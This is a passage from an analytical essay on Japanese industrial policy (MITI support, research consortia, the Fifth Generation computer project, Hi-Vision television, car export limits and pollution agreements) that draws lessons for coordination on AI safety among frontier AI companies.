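In *Growth, Productivity, and Policy Instruments During the Lost Decade* (2008), Pinkovskiy, then a student at Columbia University, repeated the exercise for the 1990s and got a similar result. Electricity, gas and water companies got most of their loans from the Japan Development Bank, and mining got by far the largest tax breaks. Support in one year explained almost none of the differences in productivity growth the year after. When he left out mining, tax breaks seemed to go with faster growth, but he attributed this to tax data that lumped all kinds of machinery together. He concluded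 that support followed political influence more than growth prospects.

This counts against the view that MITI systematically chose winners, but it does not prove the sceptics entirely right. Beason and Weinstein also found that labour and capital moved towards the favoured industries. If they were following the support, it did more than enrich shareholders, though it apparently did not make companies more productive.

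The results also cannot show that support held an industry back. Governments often help industries because they are in trouble, so aid and slow growth will go together even if the aid does some good. And a study of whole industries cannot detect the effects of a research project that cost a few billion yen a year. The two sets of findings are compatible. Politics determined where most of the money went, while a fairly cheap programme of joint research made its members slightly more inventive.

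This is a problem for the leverage account. Johnson thought politicians mostly left loans and tax breaks to the officials. If these went to politically influential industries, the ministry had less freedom to use them to reward companies that followed its visions.

### Which consortia did better

Branstetter and Sakakibara's later study also examined why some consortia worked better than others. They measured how close two companies were technologically by comparing how their patents were spread across fields. A score of 1 means the same mix of fields, and 0 means no overlap. The average consortium scored 0.47. In one of their calculations, a score of 0.68, one standard deviation higher, was associated with about 14 per cent more American patents per member. The association held in every version they tried. This may be because, as Saxonhouse argued, a company needs its own team working on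 a problem to use another company's results.

Managers who took part in some of the consortia answered a survey about them. Consortia that did more basic research did clearly better. Results did not differ measurably with whether there was a central laboratory, how often researchers from different companies met or how tightly the organisers ran the project. This is surprising because Kiyonori Sakakibara thought the joint laboratory was the most important reason for the VLSI project's success. The survey covered few consortia and relied on managers' impressions, so it may have missed a real effect, but it does not support the idea that putting rivals in one building generally makes consortia succeed.

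The size of the budget made little difference either. This may be because the authors had to assume that the money was split equally across companies and years, which would make any real effect harder to detect. They lean towards a different explanation, that the choice of members and topic matters more than the money.

*The Effect of Participation in Government Consortia on the R&D Productivity* (Lechevalier, Ikeda and Nishimura, 2008) supports the same conclusion. It followed 316 Japanese companies and their robot patents from 1991 to 2004, when the government ran 12 robotics consortia. It measured the quality of patents as well as their number, using the number of claims in each patent and how often later patents cited it. Members again looked stronger from the start, with an average of 152 robot patents each against 29 for non-members, so the study used methods similar to Branstetter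 and Sakakibara's to separate the effect of joining from the quality of the companies.

Researchers found that taking part in government-backed projects made companies' research more productive, and did so more than partnerships companies formed without the government. The effect became much larger after the late 1990s, when the ministry changed how it designed the projects. Earlier projects had narrow purposes, such as a robot for delivering meals to elderly and disabled people, and no overall strategy linked them. A humanoid robot project started in 1998 was the first with an industry-wide aim. It met some of its technical goals but led to no products, and critics called its aim too vague. Later projects worked on technologies that all robot makers needed and brought in future users, such as a security company.

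Some robot makers seemed reluctant to take part, probably because they did not want to disclose information. Toyota and Sony joined none of 17 government programmes between 1991 and 2005, while Hitachi and Toshiba each joined seven. The gains the study measured therefore came from companies willing to share some information.

Like the solar programme, the robot consortia were useful after the general visions had lost their influence. The finding that consortia did best on basic research is harder to reconcile with the catch-up account. If it is right, companies that had reached the frontier should have had more to gain from consortia, since they need more basic research. *Is Japan's Innovative Capacity in Decline?* (Branstetter and Nakamura, 2003) found that research productivity among nearly 200 Japanese companies grew more slowly in the 1990s. One likely reason was that they had to move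 from refining existing technology to making more fundamental breakthroughs.

Ray's answer is that basic research lacks the "signposts" that Western technology had provided. Its results are uncertain and much of it benefits a given company only indirectly, so it is hard to write a plan that several companies will commit to. Companies also had better partners than before. Branstetter and Nakamura found that Japanese companies that formed technology alliances with American firms received more technical knowledge and seem to have become more inventive as a result. A Japanese company at the frontier may still have gained from cooperating, but it could get some of the same benefit from an American partner without waiting a year for a committee to choose the topics.

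### Cooperation among close rivals

In theory, companies that sell the same products will cooperate less well. Suppose two companies each make a part for ¥100 and sell it for ¥110, and joint research would cut the cost to ¥90. If they sell to different customers, each can keep its price and earn ¥20 a part instead of ¥10. If they compete for the same customers, each will cut its price to win business until the price is near ¥100, and both will again earn about ¥10. Customers gain, but the companies have paid for research that left them no better off. Expecting this, they will put less into the joint project. A company that makes the same discovery on its own keeps the whole advantage, at least until its rival catches up.

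Branstetter and Sakakibara tested whether competition between members affected a consortium's results, using data on the market shares of Japanese companies in 591 product markets. For each pair of members, they calculated the share of one company's markets in which it competed with the other. More overlap was associated with worse results in most versions of the calculation. In one version, a consortium one standard deviation above average on this measure had about 8 per cent fewer American patents per member. But in the strictest versions the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and it disappeared once they included the survey answers about basic research. Branstetter and Sakakibara call this result less robust than their others.

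The data might understate the problem because the government often chose members that were not direct rivals. The average overlap was only 17 per cent, so the sample contains few consortia of direct rivals like the ones Callon studied. His pessimism is therefore compatible with the modest gains in the statistics.

In the survey answers, consortia with a wider mix of industries did somewhat worse, though the difference faded after adjusting for how basic the research was. This does not support Mariko Sakakibara's model, which suggests recruiting a mixed group. In the model, members from different industries share more, and each company does more of its own research to learn from the others. The VLSI project had such a mix when it worked with makers of cameras and printing equipment. The best combination appears to be companies that understand one another's technology but do not sell the same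 things, and such companies are not always available.

Majewski (2004), in *How Do Consortia Organize Collaborative R&D?*, read the contracts of joint research projects in the United States and found that direct competitors were more likely to pay an outsider to do the research. This lets them share the cost without showing one another how they work, but they also learn little from one another. Majewski thinks this defeats part of the purpose of the American law that encouraged such projects.

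Close competitors can most easily share work that gives none of them a market advantage over the others. The five chipmakers cooperated on silicon purity and the equipment for drawing circuits, but kept their product designs out of the joint laboratory. Frontier AI companies sell similar products to many of the same customers and have similar technology, so they could learn a lot from one another but have strong reasons to prevent it. They should find it easier to agree on a common method of testing for a dangerous ability than to show one another how their models acquired it. An outside laboratory could run the tests without passing one company's secrets to another, but the companies would learn less about how to fix any problems it found.

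## How ministries and companies parted over computers and television

Rival companies can agree on a research plan if its topics help all of them. But the technology keeps changing over the years the plan runs, and one side may decide that the plan no longer makes sense. This happened to two of Japan's most ambitious projects of the 1980s. Companies in the Fifth Generation computer project wanted to change direction, but MITI refused. In high-definition television, the companies made an official from a different ministry withdraw his suggestion to change direction.

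### A computer that would reason

By most accounts Japan's computer industry caught up with the West in the 1970s, so matching IBM was no longer much of a goal. In 1979 MITI set up a committee whose job, according to JIPDEC's *Interim Report on Fifth-Generation Computers* (1980), was to decide what kind of computer people should be using in the 1990s. JIPDEC, a foundation that promoted information processing, ran the study with a grant from the proceeds of bicycle racing. Matsuda (1993), in *The Process of Organisational Knowledge Creation and the Mechanisms of Research Management*, describes three years of discussion among researchers from universities, state laboratories and computer makers about technical goals, social needs and what a Japanese project could contribute to the rest of the world.

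The planners wanted a computer that could understand spoken instructions, reason like a person and explain how it reached its conclusions. They chose to build it with logic programming. An ordinary program tells the computer what to do at each step. In logic programming, the programmer supplies facts and rules and then asks a question. For example, the programmer might enter the facts that Kawasaki is in Japan and Japan is in Asia, with a rule that if A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C. Asked whether Kawasaki is in Asia, the computer searches for a chain of rules that gives the answer. With thousands of rules, the search branches at almost every step, and the computers of 1980 were slow at it.

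The planners therefore bet on special hardware with many processors, so that each could follow a different branch. They assumed that general-purpose computers would always be too slow for artificial intelligence (AI). Many American researchers thought so too, and MIT Technology Review notes that companies such as Symbolics, which sold specialised AI computers, had booming sales by the early 1980s. But American AI researchers had made LISP their standard programming language, while the Japanese chose Prolog, a European language designed for logic, according to Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*.

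In 1982 MITI and the companies founded an institute in Tokyo, known as ICOT, to do the research. Companies and state laboratories lent it their researchers, whereas in most earlier projects they had worked on their own premises. The US National Academies counted more than 100 of these researchers, from organisations including Fujitsu and the national telephone company.

Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the project's total cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million. That is about ¥5 billion a year over eleven years, or ¥50 million a year for each of the roughly 100 engineers. Salaries would have taken only part of this, so much of it presumably went into building machines. The project produced five models of its parallel computer, the largest with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum.

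### Why MITI kept to the plan

A few years into the project, Apollo Computer and then Sun Microsystems began selling general-purpose workstations, powerful computers for a single user. Standard parts made them fairly cheap to maintain, and their shared operating system, Unix, made them easier to program.

Cheap general-purpose machines can overtake specialised ones even if the specialised design is better. If a specialised computer starts out ten times as fast as a workstation of the same price, and workstations double in speed every 18 months, a workstation will match its original speed in five years. The specialised machine can keep its lead only if its makers improve it equally fast, and they have far fewer customers to pay for the work. Ray similarly argues that once any technology has many users, it tends to exclude alternatives, including some that might have turned out better.

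The companies in the project needed products they could sell, so they wanted to move the research to workstations. Officials preferred to keep to the original plan, according to Callon, whose case study the review summarises.

The first was the budget. Callon writes that Japan's taxpayers and Ministry of Finance "want to see something in metal in return for their yen". A new kind of computer met that requirement, but most of a workstation's innovation was in its software. An ordinary-looking computer running an unusual program would have been hard to present as the result of ¥54 billion in spending.

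The other reason was trade friction with the United States. Japan's trade surplus with the United States doubled about every two years until the mid-1980s, when it levelled off at $40 billion to $50 billion a year, and the earlier chip project had already caused a dispute. Research on a machine that might reason in ten years' time did not threaten any American company's sales, so MITI could support it more safely. Moving the project to workstations would have helped Japanese companies compete with Apollo and Sun.

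Japan did aim at an American product with TRON (The Realtime Operating System Nucleus), an attempt to create a Japanese alternative to the personal computers that Microsoft and Intel dominated. Private companies organised and paid for it, and MITI had only a limited part. Callon says this was deliberate and that TRON "could absolutely not take the shape" of MITI's other consortia, because an official project with the same aim would have looked like another unfair alliance between government and business.

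If Callon is right, American pressure helped to separate MITI from its companies. MITI could most easily fund the research that the companies were least likely to use, and it had to keep its distance from the products they most wanted to sell. The drift would then have come more from limits on what a trade ministry could be seen doing than from anyone's view of the technology.

This is one author's reading of officials' motives, and there was also a technical argument for building the computer. According to JIPDEC's closing account, the project centred on a prototype because researchers had to test and evaluate many separate technologies. That is reasonable, since a fast processor and a clever programming language might each work alone but fail together. *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, an evaluation by Stevens, a scientist at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, nevertheless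 sides with the companies. Stevens had dealt with the institute for four years and thanked its staff warmly, but he advised Japan to concentrate its basic research on software for general-purpose machines and leave the hardware to industry.

### Was the project meant to sell anything?

In June 1992, as the project was closing, the New York Times described it as "fizzling". According to the article, which Watkins reproduces, the project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that the computer industry wanted. The government was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the project, said that critics who had called it reckless ten years earlier now complained that it had not achieved its grand goals.

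Colin Garvey, who has written a history of the project, thinks this judgement uses the wrong standard. He calls the project the first large national AI effort free of both military influence and the profit motive. It was open to foreigners, aimed at public goods, and planned no commercial technology. American computer experts presented it as an economic threat anyway, and governments elsewhere believed them. On this view, the project was right to give away its software, and the giveaway can't be used to judge whether it failed.

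The planning documents support only part of this. JIPDEC's *Fifth-Generation Computer Research and Development Plan* (1982), like the interim report two years earlier, describes a computer that should come into practical use in the 1990s. Garvey may well be right that MITI had no product in mind, but the planners did expect people to use such machines, and the companies that lent their engineers presumably expected to make them. The name "fifth generation" encouraged the same expectation, since businesses had bought computers of the earlier generations.

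*Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research* (Odagiri and colleagues, 1997) defends the project in more measured terms. Odagiri and his colleagues argue that it had less need than the chip project of 1976–1980 to combine different companies' skills, and that its main benefit was spreading knowledge. Japanese researchers rarely changed employers, so what they knew tended to stay inside one company. A temporary institute let them work together for some years and then return to their companies. Odagiri and his colleagues still doubted that the project could serve as a model for later ones. The New York Times also counted training as a benefit, and estimated that hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers had learned advanced computer science.

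The project prompted governments and companies abroad to start research programmes of their own. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, recalls that European industry and universities had little contact before it. Government delegations came back from the project's conference convinced that Japan's way of organising industrial research was fundamentally better. The European Commission then set up ESPRIT, Britain set up Alvey, and joint research between companies and universities became standard. Ray cites a count of about 20 national programmes that followed the Japanese announcement. In the United States, companies formed a research consortium in Texas and the Defense Department began a long programme on intelligent systems. Garvey (2020), in *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race*, calls the result an AI arms race that lasted more than a decade.

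Ray thinks these governments copied the wrong thing. Japan had earned its reputation with projects that helped companies absorb existing technology, and it had no record in basic research on this scale. Treleaven's report is good evidence that the project influenced other governments, but much weaker evidence that the research was good, because the delegations drew their conclusions before there were any results.

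The project's success in spreading knowledge and training engineers does not justify keeping the original hardware. The institute could have lent engineers, shared ideas and published software while working on Unix workstations, and its software might then have found more users. Treleaven also praised the project's written plan, which he said felt like a road map. A clear plan helps a hundred people from different companies start work together, but it also makes a change of direction more noticeable.

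The companies stayed in the project. MITI provided most of the money and they contributed mainly people, so their c in the compliance condition was low. They could leave their engineers at the institute until the end and put their commercial effort elsewhere. MITI could decide what the institute built, but it could not make anyone sell it.

### Japan's analogue television

NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, began research on sharper television in 1970. Its system, Hi-Vision, had a picture of 1,125 lines instead of the usual 525 and a wide screen like a cinema's. Broadcasting came under the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications, MITI's rival in information policy.

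The engineers' main difficulty was fitting so much detail into one satellite channel. Fukase, in *Hi-Vision Woes*, a 1996 study of why the system sold so badly, explains their solution, which they called MUSE:

1. The studio produced a signal 60 megahertz wide, but a satellite channel had room for only 27.
2. Engineers first cut the signal to 34 megahertz by removing some of the brightness and colour information.
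3. They then sent only a quarter of the remaining picture points at a time, so that a complete set arrived over four passes.
4. The television stored the four passes, put them together and filled the gaps by averaging neighbouring points.

Viewers saw roughly the detail of a 700-line picture. The studio equipment was digital, but the satellite signal was analogue, like that of ordinary television. NHK's engineers knew that digital transmission would be better, but they did not expect it to be practical until after about 2010, and they wanted to bring MUSE, which already worked, to market.

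American engineers upset this timetable in 1990 with a new way to compress digital pictures. Besides carrying sharp pictures, digital transmission could fit five or six ordinary channels into the space of one analogue channel, so broadcasters could offer viewers more choice. Japan's hopes of setting a world standard were also fading. European governments, worried about their own television makers, had blocked the Japanese system in 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Won't Back Japan on High-Definition TV* (1989) reported that in May 1989 the US government withdrew its support for the Japanese studio standard and argued for waiting until 1994 in case something better appeared.

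Japan went ahead with regular trial broadcasts, which reached eight hours a day in November 1991. Everyone involved expected large sales, though not equally large. Fukase gives their forecasts for 1996:

| Who made the forecast | Sets expected in 1996 |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications | 4.5 million |
| NHK | 4 million |
| MITI | 3 million |
| Television makers | 1.3 million |
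| Actual number, March 1996 | 146,000 |

The makers, who would have to sell the sets, were the most cautious and still overestimated by a factor of about nine. All four had assumed that buyers would come once the price fell below ¥1 million. By 1996 the price was less than half that. Fukase reports complaints that the picture was dim and that large sets were too heavy. From their usual seats, people could hardly see any improvement on a 30-inch screen.

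### Five days in February 1994

On Friday 18 February 1994 Akimasa Egawa, the head of the posts ministry's broadcasting bureau, spoke at a policy meeting of the Japan Renewal Party, one of the parties then in government. He said that the world was moving to digital television and that analogue systems, including NHK's, were becoming useless. He added that the ministry had never stopped an existing broadcast service, but that it might review this one. The following Tuesday the business newspaper Nikkei ran the story on its front page, reporting in the headline that the trial broadcasts might end.

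NHK, the electronics industry association and MITI all objected. Egawa in effect withdrew his remarks at a press conference on Wednesday evening. The trial broadcasts would continue, and the next satellite would use MUSE as planned. According to The Independent's *Japan will continue to back high-definition TV plans*, he still expected Japan to adopt digital television eventually. Tadahiro Sekimoto, who chaired both the industry association and the electronics company NEC, called the affair "a small misunderstanding". *Standards Instability and Consumer Confidence* (Cripps, 1994), an article by a trade journalist, mentions news agency talk that Egawa might resign.

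The retraction came a day and a half after the front-page story, but on the Friday The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan stumbles in high-tech TV race* (1994) was still reporting that Japan would abandon its analogue system, and calling this an admission of a mistake. Egawa had said only that the ministry might reconsider. Even that was bad for manufacturers, who did not want customers considering a ¥600,000 television to hear that the government might replace the system.

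Hideaki Kumano, a vice minister at MITI, dismissed the debate, saying the public had already bought 20,000 sets. This is a weak argument. Replacing all of them at ¥600,000 each would have cost ¥12 billion, while Japan had spent well over $1 billion, or more than ¥100 billion, on the technology since 1970. Most of that came from the electronics industry. The manufacturers hoped to sell millions more sets, so they had much more at stake than the owners did.

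The makers had a point about timing. An official who doubts a national standard can talk to the companies before he talks to a party meeting, and Fukase writes that even people who later agreed with Egawa criticised him for not preparing the ground. Fukase also thinks the episode persuaded buyers to wait, but sales picked up after the remarks, probably because prices fell. About 20,000 sets were in use in early 1994 and 146,000 two years later. Shoppers also had doubts well before 1994. Soon after the eight-hour broadcasts began, a sales manager in Tokyo's electronics district told Cripps that Japan had old technology while the United States had new digital technology.

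Until that week the ministry had promoted MUSE more eagerly than anyone, so it was not the far-sighted side. The journalist Mamoru Sakamoto, whom Fukase quotes, pointed out that the ministry had taken the licence for trial broadcasts away from NHK and given it to an association under its influence, while NHK, the private broadcasters and the manufacturers paid the bills. In his article he described this as policy without a vision.

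### The slow change to digital

NHK changed its position within four months. In June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will Shift to Digital HDTV, Japan Firm Says*, NHK's director of engineering said it would move to digital some time after 2005 or 2010 and make an adapter for existing sets. In January 1995 NHK cut its forecast for 1996 to 300,000 sets.

The ministry returned to the subject in April 1996, when it had to allot the channels on a satellite due around 2000. The plan had been to use them for analogue high-definition broadcasts. Citing advances in digital technology, the ministry asked its advisory council for another year to decide. The Japan Times' *Will next generation satellite be analog or digital* (1997) reported that by February 1997 observers took the delay as a sign that the ministry would choose digital. Digital satellite broadcasts were due to begin in December 2000.

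Egawa's speech had failed partly because he had no leverage, but in 1996 the ministry was deciding who would get a valuable licence and on what terms. It had already seen how much private broadcasters wanted one. Fukase writes that they had gone along with the Hi-Vision trials without enthusiasm, mostly to improve their chances of getting a channel on the new satellite. By then, the media owner Rupert Murdoch was also bringing digital satellite television to Japan, and a Japanese rival was about to start its own service. In *Let a hundred channels contend*, Noble attributes the ministry's change of priorities to new technology, competition between ministries and a partial opening of the political system.

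The same conflict arose over ordinary television stations in October 1998, when a report proposed ending analogue broadcasts by 2010. The ministry again backed down after protests. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Once a Leader in TV Technology, Japan Now Lags in Digital Race*, manufacturers feared losing sales of expensive analogue sets. Japan's 126 broadcasting companies opposed any change unless the government helped pay for new equipment. A ministry official admitted that many small stations would go bankrupt if the schedule was too fast. American and British stations started digital broadcasts that autumn, while Japan planned to start in 2003.

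Japanese companies had the skills for digital television, but disagreement delayed it. Miyazaki and Sako (2000), in *Japan's National Technology Strategy for Digital Broadcasting*, compared patents and research papers from Japan and the United States and interviewed officials, broadcasters and manufacturers. The Americans were stronger in compression, but the Japanese led in receivers and broadcasting equipment, and Japanese companies did much of the component research in America. Officials liked digital television because it used the airwaves more efficiently, and manufacturers could hope to replace everyone's television, but broadcasters faced enormous costs for services that viewers might not want. Companies also wanted to recover what they had spent on the old system and protect the people who had bought it. The interviews are useful, though Miyazaki was close to the events, having sat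 on a government advisory council on telecommunications. Miyazaki and Sako also note that digital television was not going smoothly in the United States either, so waiting had some advantages.

### Who held on to the old plan

| | Fifth Generation computer | High-definition television |
|---|---|---|
| Who first pressed for a change | The computer makers | A posts ministry official |
| Who defended the old plan | MITI | Television makers, NHK and MITI |
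| Who had paid most | MITI | The electronics industry |
| What the defenders stood to lose | A visible result for the budget, and calm relations with Washington | Sales of analogue sets and the trust of their buyers |
| How it ended | MITI kept to the plan until the project closed in March 1993 | The ministry reopened the choice in 1996 and moved to digital |

In both cases, the side that had paid for the plan defended it. Changing a plan can reduce future income. That is a reason to object, whereas money already spent should not matter, since continuing won't recover it. Suppose a manufacturer has spent ¥10 billion developing analogue sets and expects another ¥3 billion of profit from them. If an announcement about digital television would cut that profit to ¥1 billion, the manufacturer would lose ¥2 billion and so has reason to object, even if it is sure that digital will replace analogue.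 MITI had no sales to protect, but to change its plan, its officials would have had to tell the Ministry of Finance that it was funding the wrong computer.

The people who pressed for a change were not necessarily the first to see that it was needed. Television makers knew about digital technology, and Sony and Matsushita were working hard to keep up with it in America and Europe, but they had no reason to say so in Japan. A ministry that relies on its companies for information will hear early about a change that creates a market for them, as workstations did, and late about one that threatens an existing market.

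The catch-up account explains the computer project best. With no foreign computer left to copy, companies and officials had different reasons for choosing which computer to build next. The sceptics' account also explains part of it, because the companies stayed in a project they no longer believed in and staying cost them little.

Television is harder to classify. In 1994 MITI, NHK and the manufacturers still agreed, but they were defending a technology that was becoming obsolete, and their agreement prolonged the mistake. The leverage account explains why the posts ministry, which had failed when it could offer only an opinion, got its way once it had licences to give out. That account also fits the private broadcasters, who joined the trials to win a channel.

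A satellite also has a launch date, so the ministry had to choose a format for it. The Fifth Generation project reached a similar point when its final stage began, but building the prototype was already the goal of that stage. Promises about AI safety that name a particular test or threshold will also go out of date, probably faster than a television standard did. If the agreement sets a date for revising them, a company can propose a change without seeming to back out, and an official can propose one without having to retract it the next day.

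## When Japanese industry agreed to hold back

Under the visions, companies mostly agreed to do more of something, such as building chip factories or lending engineers to a joint laboratory. A safety agreement often requires a company to do less, or to go more slowly, than it could, which is harder to organise. A chipmaker that trusts computer makers to expand will want to expand too, so nobody has to police the agreement. When rivals agree to limit their output, prices rise, and a company that breaks the limit earns more on each extra sale than it would have without the agreement. Its incentive to cheat grows as the others comply more closely. Sumitomo was in roughly this position when it walked out of the steel limits in 1965.

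Japanese companies have still held back for years at a time. From 1964, factories signed agreements with local governments to limit pollution. Carmakers limited their exports to the United States from 1981, and the business federation Keidanren promised in 1997 to limit industry's carbon dioxide emissions.

### Car exports to the United States, 1981–1994

When petrol prices jumped in 1979, Americans turned to small cars, which Detroit could not make fast enough. Japan's share of the American market rose from about 9 per cent in 1976 to 22 per cent in 1980. That year General Motors, Ford and Chrysler together lost $4.2 billion. The car workers' union and Ford asked the US International Trade Commission for protection. In November 1980 the commission decided by three votes to two that imports were not a substantial cause of the industry's trouble, which left the president without the usual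 legal power to restrict them. Senators John Danforth and Lloyd Bentsen then proposed a law limiting Japanese cars to 1.6 million a year for three years.

According to Cohen's *The Route to Japan's Voluntary Export Restraints on Automobiles*, a study based partly on interviews with American officials, the bill had little chance of passing. It could not have survived a veto. But President Reagan never said he would veto it, and he told Japan's foreign minister that a voluntary limit would probably stop it. Reagan wanted to help American carmakers without appearing to abandon free trade, so his trade representative, William Brock, flew to Tokyo in April 1981 with instructions not to suggest any numbers. When MITI's minister offered a one-year limit of 1.7 million cars, Brock telephoned senators in Washington and then said he worried that this would not be enough. The next day the minister offered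 further concessions, and Brock was satisfied.

Japan announced the terms on 1 May. Exports would not exceed 1.68 million cars in the year from April 1981, about 8 per cent fewer than in 1980. The limit for the second year would rise by 16.5 per cent of any growth in the American market, and the two sides would consider the third year later.

MITI then had to divide the total. Matsushita and Repeta (1982), in *Restricting the Supply of Japanese Automobiles*, cite press reports that it shared out 99 per cent according to each company's exports in 1979 and 1980, counting 1980 three or four times as heavily. It kept 1 per cent to award as it chose, and gave that to Isuzu, whose largest shareholder was General Motors. The formula was hardest on companies that were growing fast. For example, with 1980 counted three times, a maker that exported 200,000 cars in both years would get a quota of about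 190,000. A maker that exported 100,000 in 1979 and 200,000 in 1980 would get about 166,000, which is 17 per cent below its 1980 exports. Nissan and Toyota, the largest exporters, also complained about the division.

MITI normally did not say what would happen to a company that ignored its guidance, but this time the Japanese ambassador set out the consequences in a letter to the US Attorney General. Each company would report its exports, and MITI could have it punished for a false report. If any company looked likely to exceed its quota, the government would require a licence for every car exported and refuse licences above the limit. Companies that exported without a licence would be fined.

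The letter was so explicit because of American antitrust law. Companies that agreed among themselves to sell fewer cars could be sued for three times the damage, but companies obeying their government would have a defence. American manufacturers were already suing Japanese television makers over minimum export prices that MITI had arranged from 1963 to 1973. The Attorney General replied on the same day that he would regard the carmakers as compelled by their government.

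So for once p × L in the compliance condition was written down. It was also credible, since MITI could still license exports, although it had lost control over most imports. Both governments had a legal reason to make the scheme sound compulsory, but the carmakers kept to it. Cohen adds that people widely assumed MITI was delighted to finally have some control over an industry that had often ignored it.

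The table compares the limits with actual exports, using figures from *A review of Japanese voluntary export restraint (VER) on automobiles* (Atsumi, 2017). The price effects are estimates made for the International Trade Commission in *A Review of Recent Developments in the U.S. Automobile Industry* (McElroy, Creamer and Workman, 1985). The limits cover April to March and the exports cover calendar years, so small differences between them mean little.

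| Year | Limit (million cars) | Exports (million cars) | Estimated rise in price per Japanese car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 1.68 | 1.76 | $185 |
| 1982 | 1.68 | 1.69 | $359 |
| 1983 | 1.68 | 1.70 | $831 |
| 1984 | 1.85 | 1.85 | $1,300 |
| 1987 | 2.30 | 2.20 | no estimate |
| 1991 | 2.30 | 1.76 | no estimate |

### Who paid for the car limits

In 1981 the presidents of Nissan and Toyota protested angrily, and Matsushita and Repeta treated the companies' lost profits as strong evidence that the companies had not acted freely. Matsushita and Repeta thought prices probably could not rise enough to make up for the lost sales, but they turned out to be wrong.

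A rough calculation shows how the limit could have raised Japanese makers' profits. According to a newspaper report that Matsushita and Repeta cite, a Japanese maker earned about $1,300 to $1,800 on each car it sold in America. McElroy and his colleagues estimated that Japan might have sold up to a million more cars in 1984 without the limit. If the profit was $1,500 a car, selling 2.85 million cars without the limit would have earned $4.3 billion. Selling 1.85 million under it, with the extra $1,300 a car from higher prices, would have earned $5.2 billion. The real gain was smaller, because part of the price rise came from sending more expensive models, which cost more to build.

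Investors seem to have expected this. Ries (1993), in *Windfall Profits and Vertical Relationships*, examined the share prices of seven Japanese carmakers and 69 of their suppliers and concluded that the limits raised the carmakers' profits. Only large suppliers and those making specialised parts appear to have gained as well. According to Cohen, the bigger companies spent the extra money on research and new models, and moved into the larger cars on which Detroit made its best profits.

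McElroy and colleagues estimated that the limits cost American buyers $15.7 billion from 1981 to 1984, including higher prices for American cars, and accounted for 44,000 jobs at the carmakers in 1984. The cost in 1984 works out to roughly $190,000 per job, not counting jobs at suppliers.

The cost of complying therefore depended on what the other companies did. A company that cut its exports alone would have lost customers. When they all cut exports under MITI's supervision, the large exporters made more money than before, so c was negative for them. The penalty was meant to stop any of them from selling extra cars at the high prices.

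In March 1985 Reagan announced that the United States no longer wanted the limits. Japan kept them anyway, at a higher level, because it feared more trade disputes. Aizcorbe (2007), in *Japanese exchange rates, export restraints, and auto prices in the 1980s*, found from the way prices followed the yen that the limits did not hold back exports after 1986. When MITI lowered the ceiling from 2.3 million to 1.65 million in 1992, the Los Angeles Times' *Japanese Car Export Quota to Be Reduced* reported that exports were already down to about 1.73 million, so the new ceiling was only 5 per cent below actual exports. The limits ended in March 1994.

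American Compass's *The cap on cars from Japan, the rescue of Detroit* credits the scheme with saving the American car industry and creating a new one in the South, where Japanese companies built plants. Cohen, who thinks the costs far outweighed the benefits, concedes that Detroit used the time to invest and recover, which protected industries seldom do. The evidence that the scheme brought the plants is more mixed. Japanese companies made 1,500 cars in the United States in 1982 and 1.5 million in 1993, but Honda had set up its American manufacturing company in 1978 and Nissan in 1980, before the limits began.

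The limits achieved what the senators wanted from their bill, so in this case a voluntary promise replaced a law. But the promise was never tested much, because for most of the time it was in effect it either cost the large companies nothing or made them richer.

### Pollution agreements from 1964

In the early 1960s the city of Yokohama was reclaiming land from the sea for industry, and residents were petitioning against the smoke. The city had no legal power over polluters. Yokohama City's *Environmental Conservation Agreement* (2024) describes how officials collected data on residents' health, studied the winds around the bay and forecast air pollution before negotiating with the companies that wanted to build there. In December 1964 a thermal power plant signed an agreement with limits stricter than the law required, and many other companies on the coast followed.

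The city still had some leverage. A company that wants a new site has reason to stay on good terms with the city preparing the land, and designing a plant to be clean is cheaper than rebuilding it later. Both factors kept c lower than it would have been for an old factory.

Other local governments copied the idea, and by October 1992 more than 40,000 companies had signed, according to Ridgley's *Environmental Protection Agreements in Japan and the United States* (1996). The first agreements contained only vague promises, but later ones could limit emissions to half the legal limit and specify a plant's design, fuel and working hours. Some obliged the company to adopt the newest technology as it appeared, which kept the promises from going out of date. In Himeji, a city of 450,000 people, agreements with three businesses covered over 70 per cent of the air pollution.

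Many agreements also named a penalty. The company might have to publish the details of its violation in a newspaper, or let the local government suspend its operations or cut off its water. The mayor of Musashino was convicted for cutting off water, but these companies, unlike his target, had accepted the penalty in advance. It is still unclear whether a court would enforce such a clause. Ridgley found that the agreements could be read as social understandings with no legal meaning, as administrative guidance or as contracts, and that there had been too few lawsuits to decide between these readings.

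She attributes the lack of lawsuits to widespread compliance. That is plausible, but there would also have been few lawsuits if weak local governments had never checked. Measured pollution is better evidence. Matsuno (2007), in *Pollution control agreements in Japan*, reports that earlier case studies found the agreements had reduced sulphur oxides, the main pollutant from burning coal and heavy oil, more than other policies had. Researchers may have picked the more successful places for their case studies, so the finding may not hold for all 40,000 companies.

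Much of the pressure came from residents. Mori's *Development and Environmental Policy under Neo-Corporatism* cites two committees that studied Japan's clean-up and traced both national and local government measures to a fierce protest movement. Some residents' groups signed agreements themselves, and some won the right to inspect a plant. In 1991–92 about 9 per cent of agreements were between companies and residents alone.

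Parliament then passed a basic law on pollution control in 1967 and passed or amended 14 pollution laws in a single session in 1970, and the government opened an Environment Agency in 1971, according to *Thirty-five years of environmental policy in Japan*. In 1972 a court held six companies in the industrial city of Yokkaichi jointly liable for residents' asthma, although nobody could say whose smoke had made which person ill. Under a 1973 compensation law, described in *The 1973 Japanese Law for the Compensation of Pollution-Related Health Damage* (2011), certified victims could recover their medical costs and lost earnings entirely at polluters' expense. Most of the money for victims of general air pollution came from a charge that rose with a company's emissions.

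Kazuo Matsushita (2015) lists lawsuits and compensation among the reasons Japan's air became cleaner, because companies learned that a heavy polluter could no longer survive. He also thinks pollution controls led to better-run plants and saved energy, which recovered some of the cost. The government helped with the rest through cheap loans for anti-pollution investment. *Ecological modernization in Japan* (Elliott and Okubo, 2016) examines these loans alongside the agreements.

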